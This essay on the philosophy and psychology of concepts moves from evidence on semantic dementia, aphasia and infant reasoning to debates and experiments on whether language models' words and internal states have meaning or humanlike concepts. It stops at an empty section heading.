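Semantic dementia has almost the opposite effect to the aphasia of S.A. and G.S. This disease of the front part of the temporal lobes gradually destroys people's knowledge of what things are. *Semantic word category processing in semantic dementia and posterior cortical atrophy* (Shebani, Patterson and colleagues, 2017) describes patients who have trouble with spoken and written words, real objects, pictures, everyday sounds and smells. Their memory for events, non-verbal problem-solving and grammar stay fairly good until late in the disease.

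Together, the two conditions show a double dissociation between grammar and knowledge of things, but word meanings decline along with that knowledge. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, note that a patient who fails with a particular concept on one test tends to fail with it on others. This suggests that people understand "camel" by drawing on what they know about camels. A sceptic could use Kean and colleagues' argument to say that the disease happens to damage two neighbouring stores, one for words and one for things, but two separate stores would be unlikely to lose the same items.

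Patients lose this knowledge in a fairly regular order. They recognise a horse for longer than a buffalo, and they remember that a camel has a mouth after they have forgotten that it has a hump. They may call a robin a bird, and later just an animal. Horses are also more familiar than buffaloes, so Rogers and colleagues used sets of three items that were equally familiar but differed in typicality. Healthy people were slightly better at naming the untypical items, while the patients were better at naming the typical ones. The patients also sorted pictures into groups, such as creatures of the land, water and air. With ambiguous cases like penguins left out, they sorted about 91% of typical and moderately typical items correctly, but only 64% of untypical ones. Healthy people sorted 98% of the untypical items correctly.

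This is better evidence for prototype theory than ratings are. People will rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, perhaps just to give the experimenter an answer, but that doesn't explain why a patient puts an atypical animal in the wrong group. Typicality is evidently related to how the brain stores or uses knowledge.

The disease could have this effect even if the brain doesn't store a weighted list of features. Rogers and colleagues think that the brain represents similar things by similar patterns of activity, which the disease blurs. A blurred pattern for a typical animal still resembles those for other animals of its kind. A jellyfish has no eyes, fins or tail, so its pattern is already closer to that of a plant, and a little blurring may be enough to confuse the two. Knowledge stored as a set of remembered examples could also fail in the same order. The effect doesn't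 have to come from lost knowledge, either. Stroke patients whose main difficulty was controlling how they used their knowledge were also much worse at sorting untypical items (69%).

Fodor could say that these patients have lost only beliefs about buffaloes. But if a patient no longer knew anything that let her respond to buffaloes or ask someone else about them, she would presumably lose the concept BUFFALO too, because nothing would maintain its link to buffaloes.

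### Infants, animals and children without language

Adults with aphasia had decades of language before they lost it, so they can't show whether thought could develop without it. Infants and animals provide better evidence. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) cite complex reasoning in both groups as part of their case for a language of thought. They argue that such a system has a cluster of features, including separate parts, symbols that stay the same when they change roles, and logical operators such as NOT and OR. If creatures without speech can reason in ways that require these features, the features can't come from a spoken language.

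Much of the debate is about reasoning by elimination (A or B, not A, therefore B). In a 2018 experiment, Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and his colleagues showed 12- and 19-month-olds two objects whose tops looked the same. The objects went behind a screen, and a cup scooped one up so that only the object's top was visible. The infants then saw which object was still behind the screen. They looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the kind of object they had just seen behind the screen rather than the other one, as if they had worked out what should be in the cup.

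Older children fail a harder test. An experimenter hides one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must have a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance of having one. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found that children of two and a half don't reliably choose the certain cup, and children older than that fail more complex versions. This might mean that children need some language before they can reason by elimination. Kean and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the attention and self-control needed for such tasks develop slowly.

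Carey and Brian Leahy think that children under four may not represent alternatives at all. A child might guess that the cup holds A, and guess again if that turns out to be wrong. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* argues against this on the grounds that guessing would produce too many errors. Someone who guesses between two possibilities, and guesses again at random after seeing that the first guess was wrong, is right ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% of the time. In one experiment, infants learned which object a person preferred by working out what she had chosen. If they had been guessing, she would have seemed to choose the other object a quarter of the time, and earlier research had found that infants don't attribute a preference to someone that inconsistent. This is a good argument against guessing, though it assumes that infants treat their own wrong guesses as they would treat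 choices they actually saw.

The evidence from animals is similar. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* lists great apes, baboons and grey parrots among the species that seem to make simple logical inferences. But in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) say the extent of such reasoning in other species is a matter of "intense debate". Lupyan also rejects the larger conclusion, arguing in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023) that human thinking doesn't fit the predictions about separate parts, stable symbols and logical operators well. For example, he found adults who classify 798 as odd even though they know the rule. Such mistakes show that people don't always think by rules, but a mind with logical symbols could still make them.

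Some deaf children spend years with hardly any language, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, report that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about causes and know a great deal about the world, although some of their reasoning develops late. The delays may occur because they missed out on what other people could have told them. Words can still help by drawing attention to a relation. Young children do better on some tasks about relative size if an adult calls the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby".

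### Is language for thinking or for communicating?

Fedorenko and colleagues use much of this evidence to argue that language isn't necessary for thought, since some people with severe aphasia can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and understand what others believe. They also argue that language isn't sufficient for thought, because some people with schizophrenia or brain damage reason badly while their language remains largely intact. The researchers have found no form of thinking that always requires language, though they allow that someone might still find one.

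Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have features that make communication efficient. Common words tend to be short, and grammars tend to keep related words close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between directly related words add up to 13 in English order, 15 in Japanese order, and 20 and 22 in two orders that are rare among the world's languages. This is weaker evidence about thought, because someone who used sentences only for thinking would also have limited memory and so benefit from keeping related words together. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that some of these features have other possible explanations.

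Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them. Fedorenko and colleagues define language as what lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world and reasoning with it, though Watumull complains that they define neither. His better objection is that brain damage may affect the use of language without destroying the underlying knowledge. Some people can't read but otherwise have normal language, and nobody concludes that they don't know their language. Similarly, S.A. might have kept a knowledge of grammar that he could use for reasoning but not for understanding sentences. Watumull adds that people who notice no inner voice may still be using language unconsciously.

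Both suggestions are possible, but they don't explain why healthy people's language areas show so little activity while they look for rules. Watumull would deny that this matters, since he thinks no experiment could overturn what we learn from introspection about putting thoughts into words. He also uses "language" for a general system that can combine words, numbers or musical notes, and calls it "effectively a 'language of thought'". If that is what he means, he could accept that S.A. reasons without English. He and Fodor would then agree that people think in an inner system, but still disagree about how it relates to speech.

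### What this means for words and concepts

There is good evidence that adults use their concepts when they understand speech, if "concepts" means what people know about things. The best evidence comes from semantic dementia, because patients fail on the same items whether they are tested with words or pictures. Aphasia studies also show that this knowledge can survive the loss of much of a person's language.

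Children also very likely have some concepts before they have words for them. Even those who doubt that infants can reason by elimination usually accept that infants have core knowledge of objects and agents. But not every concept need come before its word, as CARBURETTOR suggests, and labels seem to help with relations such as size.

None of these experiments tests whether words get their content from concepts. A philosopher who explains meaning by public use can accept that S.A. works out, without words, how to reverse a list, and still say that "reverse" means what it does because of how English speakers use it. The evidence does count against Davidson's view that only creatures who interpret speech can think. Evidence from infants and animals matters more here than evidence from people with aphasia, who had interpreted speech for most of their lives.

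The evidence also doesn't settle whether concepts are atoms, prototypes or theories. An infant who works out which object is in the cup must represent that object and rule out the other one. Her representation could be a symbol without parts, a set of typical features or part of a small theory of objects, and in each case she would look longer at the wrong object.

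## What each theory implies about meaning in language models

Philosophers developed theories of content for people and animals, but such a theory should also apply to a machine that produces fluent English. A language model is a neural network, a system of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. At first, "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. The vectors then pass through many layers, and each layer updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in the two cases. The model uses the final vectors to calculate a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first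 stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the connections so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of human text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers.

Suppose a language model outputs "cows eat grass". We can ask whether the sentence means anything and whether anything inside the model is about cows, and the answers may differ. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, though nothing inside the photocopier is about pesticides. A dog may think about its master without producing any sentences. To make the second question concrete, imagine that researchers find a pattern in the model's vectors that is active whenever a text is about cows, whether the word is "cow", "heifer" or the French "vache". Each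 theory of concepts sets a different condition for calling this pattern a concept of cows.

### The octopus and the telegraph

Nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more words. Harnad called this the grounding problem in 1990. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied it to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment, retold in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025). Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its replies are plausible, but when the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus can't connect the signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller concluded that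 a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what words mean.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They don't think the octopus case has an obvious answer, because the answer depends on what a state needs in order to represent something. They also point out that some models now process images together with text, so an argument from lack of contact with the world applies only to models that process text alone.

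### A link to cows that runs through text

An atomist asks whether a lawlike link connects cows with the model's cow state. A text-only model has no direct contact with cows, but cows cause people to think and write about them, and the writing activates the state. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even a simple causal theory of content may allow such an indirect link. They add that a thing needn't cause its representation. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm, but the storm doesn't cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both.

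Fodor let other people be part of the link between a concept and what it refers to when he said that he could tell elms from beeches by asking a botanist. Similarly, if a farmer types a description of an animal in her yard, that animal is one of the causes of the language model's internal state for "cow".

Williams sees a significant obstacle in how often people write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. This is a problem for any theory based on how well a state correlates with cows. It matters less for Fodor's theory, which allows almost anything to cause COW as long as the links between COW and its other causes depend on its link with cows, and not the reverse. The cow state seems to meet this condition for some errors. If the farmer mistakes a horse for a cow on a dark night and types "there's a cow in the lane", the horse activates the state, but only because people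 normally use "cow" for cows.

The text itself is a harder case, because Fodor's conditions suggest that the model's state means something like *text about cows*. If cows stopped causing people to write about them, existing text about cows would still activate the state in a trained model. But if text about cows stopped activating it, cows couldn't activate it either. The link with cows therefore depends on the link with text and not the reverse. Patterns of light on the retina raise the same difficulty for people, but people have several senses, whereas cows can affect a text-only model only through text.

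This verdict doesn't depend on how well the model performs. A text-only model could answer every question about cows correctly and still not meet Fodor's conditions, while one that answered badly might satisfy a looser causal theory. An atomist could object that Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary.

### Similarity and structure

If concepts are prototypes, the cow state should be graded. A description of an ordinary dairy cow should produce a pattern closer to the average for cows than a description of a shaggy dwarf cow that lives indoors. Language models at least have the kind of space this requires. Williams notes that even simple ones put words with similar meanings close together, with "country", "town" and "city" in one cluster and "income", "payment" and "costs" in another.

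But prototype theory doesn't settle whether the state is about cows. A prototype containing HOOVES and GIVES MILK is about cows only if those features are about hooves and milk, and inside a model the features are just more vectors. The theory must be combined with another account of content, for models as for people.

One such account appeals to the structure of the whole space. The distances between dots on a map mirror the distances between towns, and perhaps a model's states represent things because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Williams argues that mirroring alone is too easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy without the brain representing asteroids. The system must also exploit the match. First, its processing must respond to the relation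 among its inner states. Slight differences in the colour of neurons fail this condition, because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success at some task must depend on how closely that relation matches the one among the things represented.

A language model might meet both conditions without representing anything but language. Because people write about the world, the statistics of their words partly mirror it, so a model could succeed by matching those statistics and match the world only as a side effect. But word statistics sometimes differ from the facts. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Williams suggests adjusting a model's inner geometry to fit either the pattern of word use or the pattern of countries and capitals more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more.

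### Drawing the right inferences

On Carey's version of the theory theory, and on conceptual role theories generally, the cow state is about cows if it plays the right part in reasoning. For example, it should help the model infer from "Daisy is a cow" that Daisy is an animal and was once a calf.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models probably already have important parts of meaning in this sense. They first deny that reference determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", though neither exists, and can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live. They then argue that text is good evidence of conceptual roles because people's concepts helped to produce it, just as one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. The octopus would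 lack part of the role of COCONUT, such as what coconuts look like. But people had a meaningful concept of water before they discovered its chemical composition, and the discovery enriched that concept. If this is right, researchers can't show that a model lacks concepts from its design and training data, and have to examine how its inner states are related.

The examples show that an expression can be meaningful without referring to anything, but they don't show that meaning never depends on reference. APHID-SIZED ACCORDION presumably gets its content from APHID and ACCORDION, and aphids and accordions exist. Millière and Buckner also question whether learned correlations between words amount to inferences or only simulate them. They point out that Ned Block, a leading advocate of conceptual role theory, required conceptual roles to connect perception with action. On his version, a text-only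 model apparently has no concepts, whatever its internal states are like. Holism is also a problem, since no model's states are related to one another in exactly the way a person's concepts are.

Logical words should be the easiest case for conceptual role theories. A model might use "and" according to the usual rules, going from two sentences to their conjunction and back. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that an electrical gate follows the same pattern if it gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the items it joins are already true or false. This is a good objection to fixing the meaning of "and" separately from everything else. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that the whole network of roles fixes the meanings of all its parts together, but they would then have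 to show that the network fits only one subject matter.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory of public reason-giving to language models. Brandom gave priority to inferences such as the one from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", which people accept without applying a rule of logic. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models likewise learn inferences from examples of use. They compare the ratings in fine-tuning to the sanctions by which a community enforces its norms. They think they can leave open whether models have intentions, because Brandom explains content by norms for language rather than by mental states.

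They conclude that models produce meaning without representing the world. If someone replaced every "apples are red" in the training data with "apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably repeat the falsehood. But a child who had never seen an apple would also believe what everyone told her, and her false belief would still be about apples. The example shows that a text-only model depends on human testimony, but it doesn't show that the model represents nothing.

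Fodor and Lepore objected to all inferential theories of meaning on the grounds that inferential roles are not compositional. If people infer that something is dangerous from its being a brown cow, but not from its being brown or from its being a cow, then the inferential role of "brown cow" doesn't follow from the roles of its parts. Arai and Tsugawa accept that meaning is only partly compositional. They add that a model learns "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, and that nothing marks the first as true by virtue of meaning. They may be right, but this makes holism harder to avoid, because there is then no basis for counting some learned patterns as part of what "cow" means and excluding others.

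Arai and Tsugawa also admit they haven't shown that models count as rational participants in Brandom's sense. A low rating corrects a model's output, but correction alone doesn't make the model a participant in giving and asking for reasons.

### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner describe two testable conditions that theories of representation tend to share. The first is that a state carries information about something. Researchers test this by training a probe, a simple program that tries to predict a feature of the text from the model's internal state. The second is that the model uses the information. They test this by changing the state and seeing whether the output changes in a way that makes sense.

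For example, the verb after "the keys to the cabinet" should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. If a probe can detect from the model's state that the subject is plural, the state carries that information. If removing the information makes the model produce verbs that don't agree with their subjects, the model was using it. The cow state would pass if a probe could detect from it that a text was about cows, and if removing it disrupted the model's output about cows but not about other topics.

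Passing both tests doesn't make the state capable of misrepresentation. Suppose it is also active for some descriptions of bison. It could be a cow state that sometimes misrepresents bison as cows, or a cow-or-bison state that is always accurate, and a probe might succeed whether it was trained to detect cows or to detect cows and bison together. This is the disjunction problem again, and more probing won't solve it because the tests don't show what the state is supposed to do.

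Many philosophers therefore add an account of function. Evolution might give an animal's neurons their functions, and Millière and Buckner suggest that training can do the same for a model's states. Once a theory sets a standard of correctness, researchers can look for errors. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, they can check whether the probe classifies the state as plural, then change the state to singular and see whether the model produces the right verb. If the probe does classify the state as plural and the change corrects the verb, that is evidence that a false representation caused the mistake.

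The cow state's function depends on what training rewarded. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news doesn't spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that then completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Pretraining rewards only prediction. In fine-tuning, people may rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, so an answer's truth can affect how the model develops. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, concludes that such fine-tuning can give a model tasks that concern the world.

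The raters could share the mistake about Kraków and would then reward "Warsaw". That doesn't defeat the proposal, because the truth may still explain most of their ratings, but fine-tuning rewards truth only through what raters believe. Williams also doesn't rule out that a model with no fine-tuning represents the world as a means to prediction. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then change some of them.

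Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to giving fine-tuning this special role. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good at conversation that fine-tuning changes nothing in it. The models before and after fine-tuning would have identical parameters, yet only the second would refer to anything. If people posted copies of both online, some would understand language and other identical copies would not, which Søgaard finds absurd. Someone who explains content by history can accept this result, as most people accept that a photograph of one identical twin isn't a photograph of the other. But they must also accept that no test of the two models' behaviour or inner workings could reveal which one refers.

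### Whether models borrow reference from people

A model's sentence might mean something even if its cow state doesn't. Mandelkern and Linzen argue for this from Kripke's and Putnam's work on ignorance and error. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's adaptation of their example, Lucy's only belief about Peano, which she got from an unreliable website, is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, as in Kripke's Gödel case, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the same goes for models. They argue that a model's inputs are words with a history of use, not just strings of letters, so its "Peano" refers to Peano and its "cow" refers to cows.

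Kripke thought the chain also required speakers to intend to use a name as others had. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so she isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only an intention to belong to a community of speakers, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it. Koch holds that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp rejects the requirement. She points to young children and to people who refer to something involuntarily, and argues that repeating a word mechanically can be enough to refer.

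Lederman and Mahowald compare models with libraries and copying machines, whose texts mean something because people wrote the originals. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models depend on meanings people have supplied, but say this circumvents the grounding problem instead of solving it. The two views are compatible if the first is about a model's sentences and the second is about its inner states.

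Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source for that name were a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot would be talking about the boxer when it told a customer called Muhammad his credit score. A defender could reply that the customer's details in the conversation are the relevant source, but then reference would depend on more than the training data.

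New names are a problem for all these views. Suppose a model draws a cow out of keyboard characters and calls its left horn "Zib". Nobody has used "Zib" for that horn before, so the model has no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to name the horn, if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes them to it. Pepp suggests that a model may have a more primitive capacity to have a particular thing in mind. Either answer could be right, but both rely on facts about what goes on in the model, and the appeal to inherited reference was supposed to make those facts unnecessary.

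Søgaard also thinks that this theory lets models inherit reference too easily. A model might learn nothing from its training data except that capital letters often follow full stops, yet its words would have the same history as those of a better model. This objection is strong if inherited reference is meant to explain understanding, but weaker if the claim is only about what the words refer to, since Lucy refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. It still shows that, on this theory, whether a model's words refer depends on where they came from, regardless of what the model does with them.

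### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy refers to Peano, but deny that a model can do what she does. Their argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

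They defend the first premise with ambiguous sentences. For example, Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat, so they reasonably take her to mean one. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention determined what she said, despite her listeners' interpretation.

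Such cases show that an intention can select one of a word's existing meanings, but not that the word would have no meaning without it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore give a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. A British speaker who says there is something in the boot may mean the boot of a car, while a Canadian means footwear. Something has to connect an utterance with one set of conventions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intentions and beliefs can do so. These needn't be conscious, as long as Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and one of them explains her choice of words.

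The photocopier is an obvious counterexample, since it has no intentions but its copies have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copy has meaning because Carson's intentions lie behind the text and the machine preserves it. A model composes new sentences, and they argue that it does so without being sensitive to meaning. If a community's language had the same sentences as English in the same patterns but with wildly different meanings, a model trained on its texts would produce exactly the same outputs as one trained on English. But a photocopier would also produce the same copies in both communities, and they would mean something in each. So insensitivity to meaning can't by itself show that an output is meaningless, though composing new sentences may well require more than copying does.

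For the second premise, they argue that a model lacks even implicit beliefs about what words mean. Its tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector for the animal and the equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates which it is processing. It is trained throughout to predict tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and chooses words to express that. A model calculates probabilities and picks a token partly at random, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

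The point about "bat" holds only for the first vector. Later layers update it in context, as they do with "bank", so a model could in principle distinguish the two kinds of bat. Nerve cells don't carry labels that identify their subject matter either. And Millière and Buckner warn against inferring a system's abilities from its training goal, since a system trained to predict text may develop other abilities. The contrast with Sita assumes that nothing in the model plays the part of her memories, which researchers would have to check. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that even two different vectors for "bat" need something to connect them with bats. That is a fair reply, but it makes their second premise depend on the theory of content for inner states, which was already in dispute.

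Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain how people can learn so much from a language model's outputs if those outputs are meaningless. If an ant happened to leave a trail that looked like an English sentence, people would read it as if a speaker had written it, and they read models' outputs the same way. When a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that bats can, readers assume it means the animals rather than baseball bats, because only then is the answer relevant. But the comparison with the ant leaves out that the chatbot's answer, unlike the accidental trail, depends on many sentences people wrote about flying mammals.

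### Six positions on what models have

Søgaard organises the debate with two distinctions. One is between inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. The other is between reference that depends on structure inside the model and reference that depends on outside causes. He finds five positions in the literature:

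- Models have only syntax, as Bender and Koller hold.
- Models have inferential semantics but don't refer to anything, a view he attributes to Piantadosi and Hill.
- Models also refer, because their inner structure resembles the structure of what the words are about. Søgaard defended this himself in earlier work.
- Models refer because their words belong to chains of human use, as Mandelkern and Linzen hold.
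- Only chatbots trained on human feedback refer, as Patrick Butlin and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold.

He argues against the first position that models are too small to memorise most of their training data, so they have to infer what comes next. To infer well, they need a model of how things are related, such as that cars are vehicles. He suspects that defenders of the first position would accept this and simply call it syntax.

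Søgaard argues against the second position by pointing out that researchers can match the vector spaces of two languages closely enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only relations between words. But English and French speakers write about the same world, so their words would form similar patterns even if none of a model's inner states were about anything except words. Søgaard partly allows for this by calling the result weak referential semantics, which connects a model to other representations of the world, not to the world itself.

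He favours a sixth position, which combines inner structure with outside causes. Colour words may get their reference mainly from structure, because colours resemble one another in systematic ways, while names like "James" depend on who gave the name to whom. Different words plausibly work differently, and the combination avoids making reference depend entirely on a word's history. "Cow" could draw on both sources, since cows also resemble other animals systematically and people have long used the word for them. But if the two sources disagreed, for example because a model's cow state fitted bison better than cows, a defender of the theory would still need to explain which source determines when the state is wrong.

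## What experiments on language models show about their concepts

Researchers can test whether models have states that behave as each theory of concepts predicts, although they can't look up what a model's cow state refers to. Some experiments use only a model's answers. Others measure its vectors, which requires access to its inner workings. Researchers therefore mostly run these on open models, which anyone can download, rather than on the leading commercial ones.

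### Typicality in models' vectors

If models have prototypes like people's, their vectors should reflect that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this on more than 40 open models. They used data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, collected from people in the 1970s by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg.

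They first had a program group the items by how close their vectors were, without telling it the human categories. They scored the groups on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with those categories. The vectors that models start from scored about 0.45 on average, and the vectors from each model's best layer scored about 0.55. BERT, an older and much smaller kind of model that learns to fill in missing words, scored 0.60.

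To measure typicality, they compared the vector **a** for each item with the vector **b** for the category's name, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Robin" should therefore have a higher cosine with "bird" than "penguin" does. For most models, the cosines correlated with human ratings at less than 0.2. BERT again did better, at 0.38.

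Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their internal structure. The claim about boundaries is well supported, but the claim about internal structure depends on the measure. They used cosine similarity to compare each member with the category's name, whereas a prototype summarises the category's members. A cosine with "bird" might reflect how strongly two words are associated, which Hampton showed to be different from typicality. Measuring each bird's distance from an average of many birds would be closer to what prototype theorists have in mind.

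Models agree with people more when researchers ask them for ratings. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. But ratings alone are weak evidence of a prototype, since people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others.

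### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used a different method and found much closer agreement with people. They showed the open model LLaMA3-70B examples of descriptions paired with the right words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. The model produced the expected word 80% of the time with one example and 89% with 24. They then studied the vector the model formed from the description just before it produced the word.

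Comparing the language model's vector for each object with a prototype for each category placed 90.6% of the objects in the category people had given them. The same method placed 77.9% correctly when it used an older kind of word vector, which doesn't change with context. The model's vectors also predicted people's ratings of particular features, such as the speed or size of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of a category and a feature.

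A word's starting vector is fixed, while Xu and colleagues used vectors formed in context. This difference may explain part of the contrast, but not all of it, because Shani and colleagues also tried later layers, with each word inside a short prompt. The layers that separated categories best did even worse on typicality than the starting vectors. But a bare word in a prompt does little to elicit what a model has learned about robins, while a description supplies some of that information and the examples show that the task is to identify a concept.

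The two studies also measured different things, since typicality combines many features and a rating for speed concerns only one. A model could place cheetahs correctly for speed and size without its vector for "cheetah" being especially close to its vector for "animal". The results are therefore compatible, but a study would have to apply both measures to the same vectors to show how much each difference matters.

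Neither study gives evidence for prototypes over remembered examples. Xu and colleagues got similar results when they sorted objects by comparing them with individual members of each category. They take their findings to support conceptual role theories, because the pattern of relations among the vectors stayed stable across different sets of examples. LLaMA3-70B had not been fine-tuned, so training to predict text was enough to produce this pattern. If reference requires fine-tuning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, a model can have much of the structure of human concepts before it refers to anything.

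When people saw three objects and chose the odd one out, the model's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with one another, the highest possible score was about 68%. The model did worst where people had relied on colour and texture. Xu and colleagues compare this weakness to the differences between what people blind from birth and sighted people know about colour. A blind person can presumably still think about red things, so the gap doesn't settle the question of reference.

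### Kinds of fir tree

People and models agree less about more specific categories. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses, and gave eight open models the same task. At best, a quarter of the examples a model produced most readily were also those people produced most readily. The models also made up kinds by copying the form of real names. After the Douglas fir, for example, one listed a "red California fir", which doesn't exist. But the same model named 26 real kinds of orchid, compared with 5 in the human data.

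The models did better at recognising typical examples than at producing them. Pedrotti and colleagues took the kind that people thought of most readily and the kind they thought of least readily, and checked which one a model found more probable in a sentence like "a shot glass is a type of glass". The best model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, gave the higher probability to the kind people thought of more readily in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on how many kinds people had listed, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when the two kinds differed more in how readily people thought of them, so its probabilities partly reflected this gradation. Two models that were also trained on images did no better than the others overall, which is some evidence that a lack of training on images wasn't the main problem.

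All these studies compare a model with the average of many people, but a model may match that average well without resembling any one speaker or the community as a whole. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that three models gave much less varied word associations than a sample of 100 people did, and that the models with the least varied answers generally gave the associations most typical of people.

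More capable models may draw more humanlike inferences about typicality when they can reason first. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether models, like people, infer how typical an event is from the way someone brings it up in conversation. Models drew both inferences that people drew in only 6 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and 4 of those 6 involved larger models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The study concerns events, so it bears only indirectly on concepts like BIRD.

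### Causal judgements

The theory theory predicts that someone with our concepts can reason about causes. One test of this is explaining away. Suppose only rain and a sprinkler wet the lawn, and each occurs independently on half of all days. The lawn is then wet on three quarters of days, so if you find it wet, the probability that it rained is two thirds. If you then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to one half, because the sprinkler already explains the wet lawn.

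Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave people and four models problems of this form. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct pattern and explained causes away, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 didn't. Both people and models tended to treat the two causes as related when they should have treated them as independent, though Claude did this least.

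Models also infer causes where there are none. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes 1,000 medical scenarios in which the evidence didn't support any causal link, such as patients recovering just as often without a drug as with it. Every model tested still judged the supposed causes to be effective. The researchers think this supports the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. But the error alone doesn't show that models lack the concept CAUSE, since the task comes from psychology, where it is known to produce the same illusion in people.

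These experiments show that some models can use causal information. They don't show that a model's beliefs about causes fix the content of its concepts, and the experiments on invented categories didn't show this for people either. The experiments on models also don't test essentialism. Asking a model whether Keil's altered raccoon is still a raccoon would reveal little, because its training text probably includes accounts of the experiment and its results.

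### Models that can define a concept but misapply it

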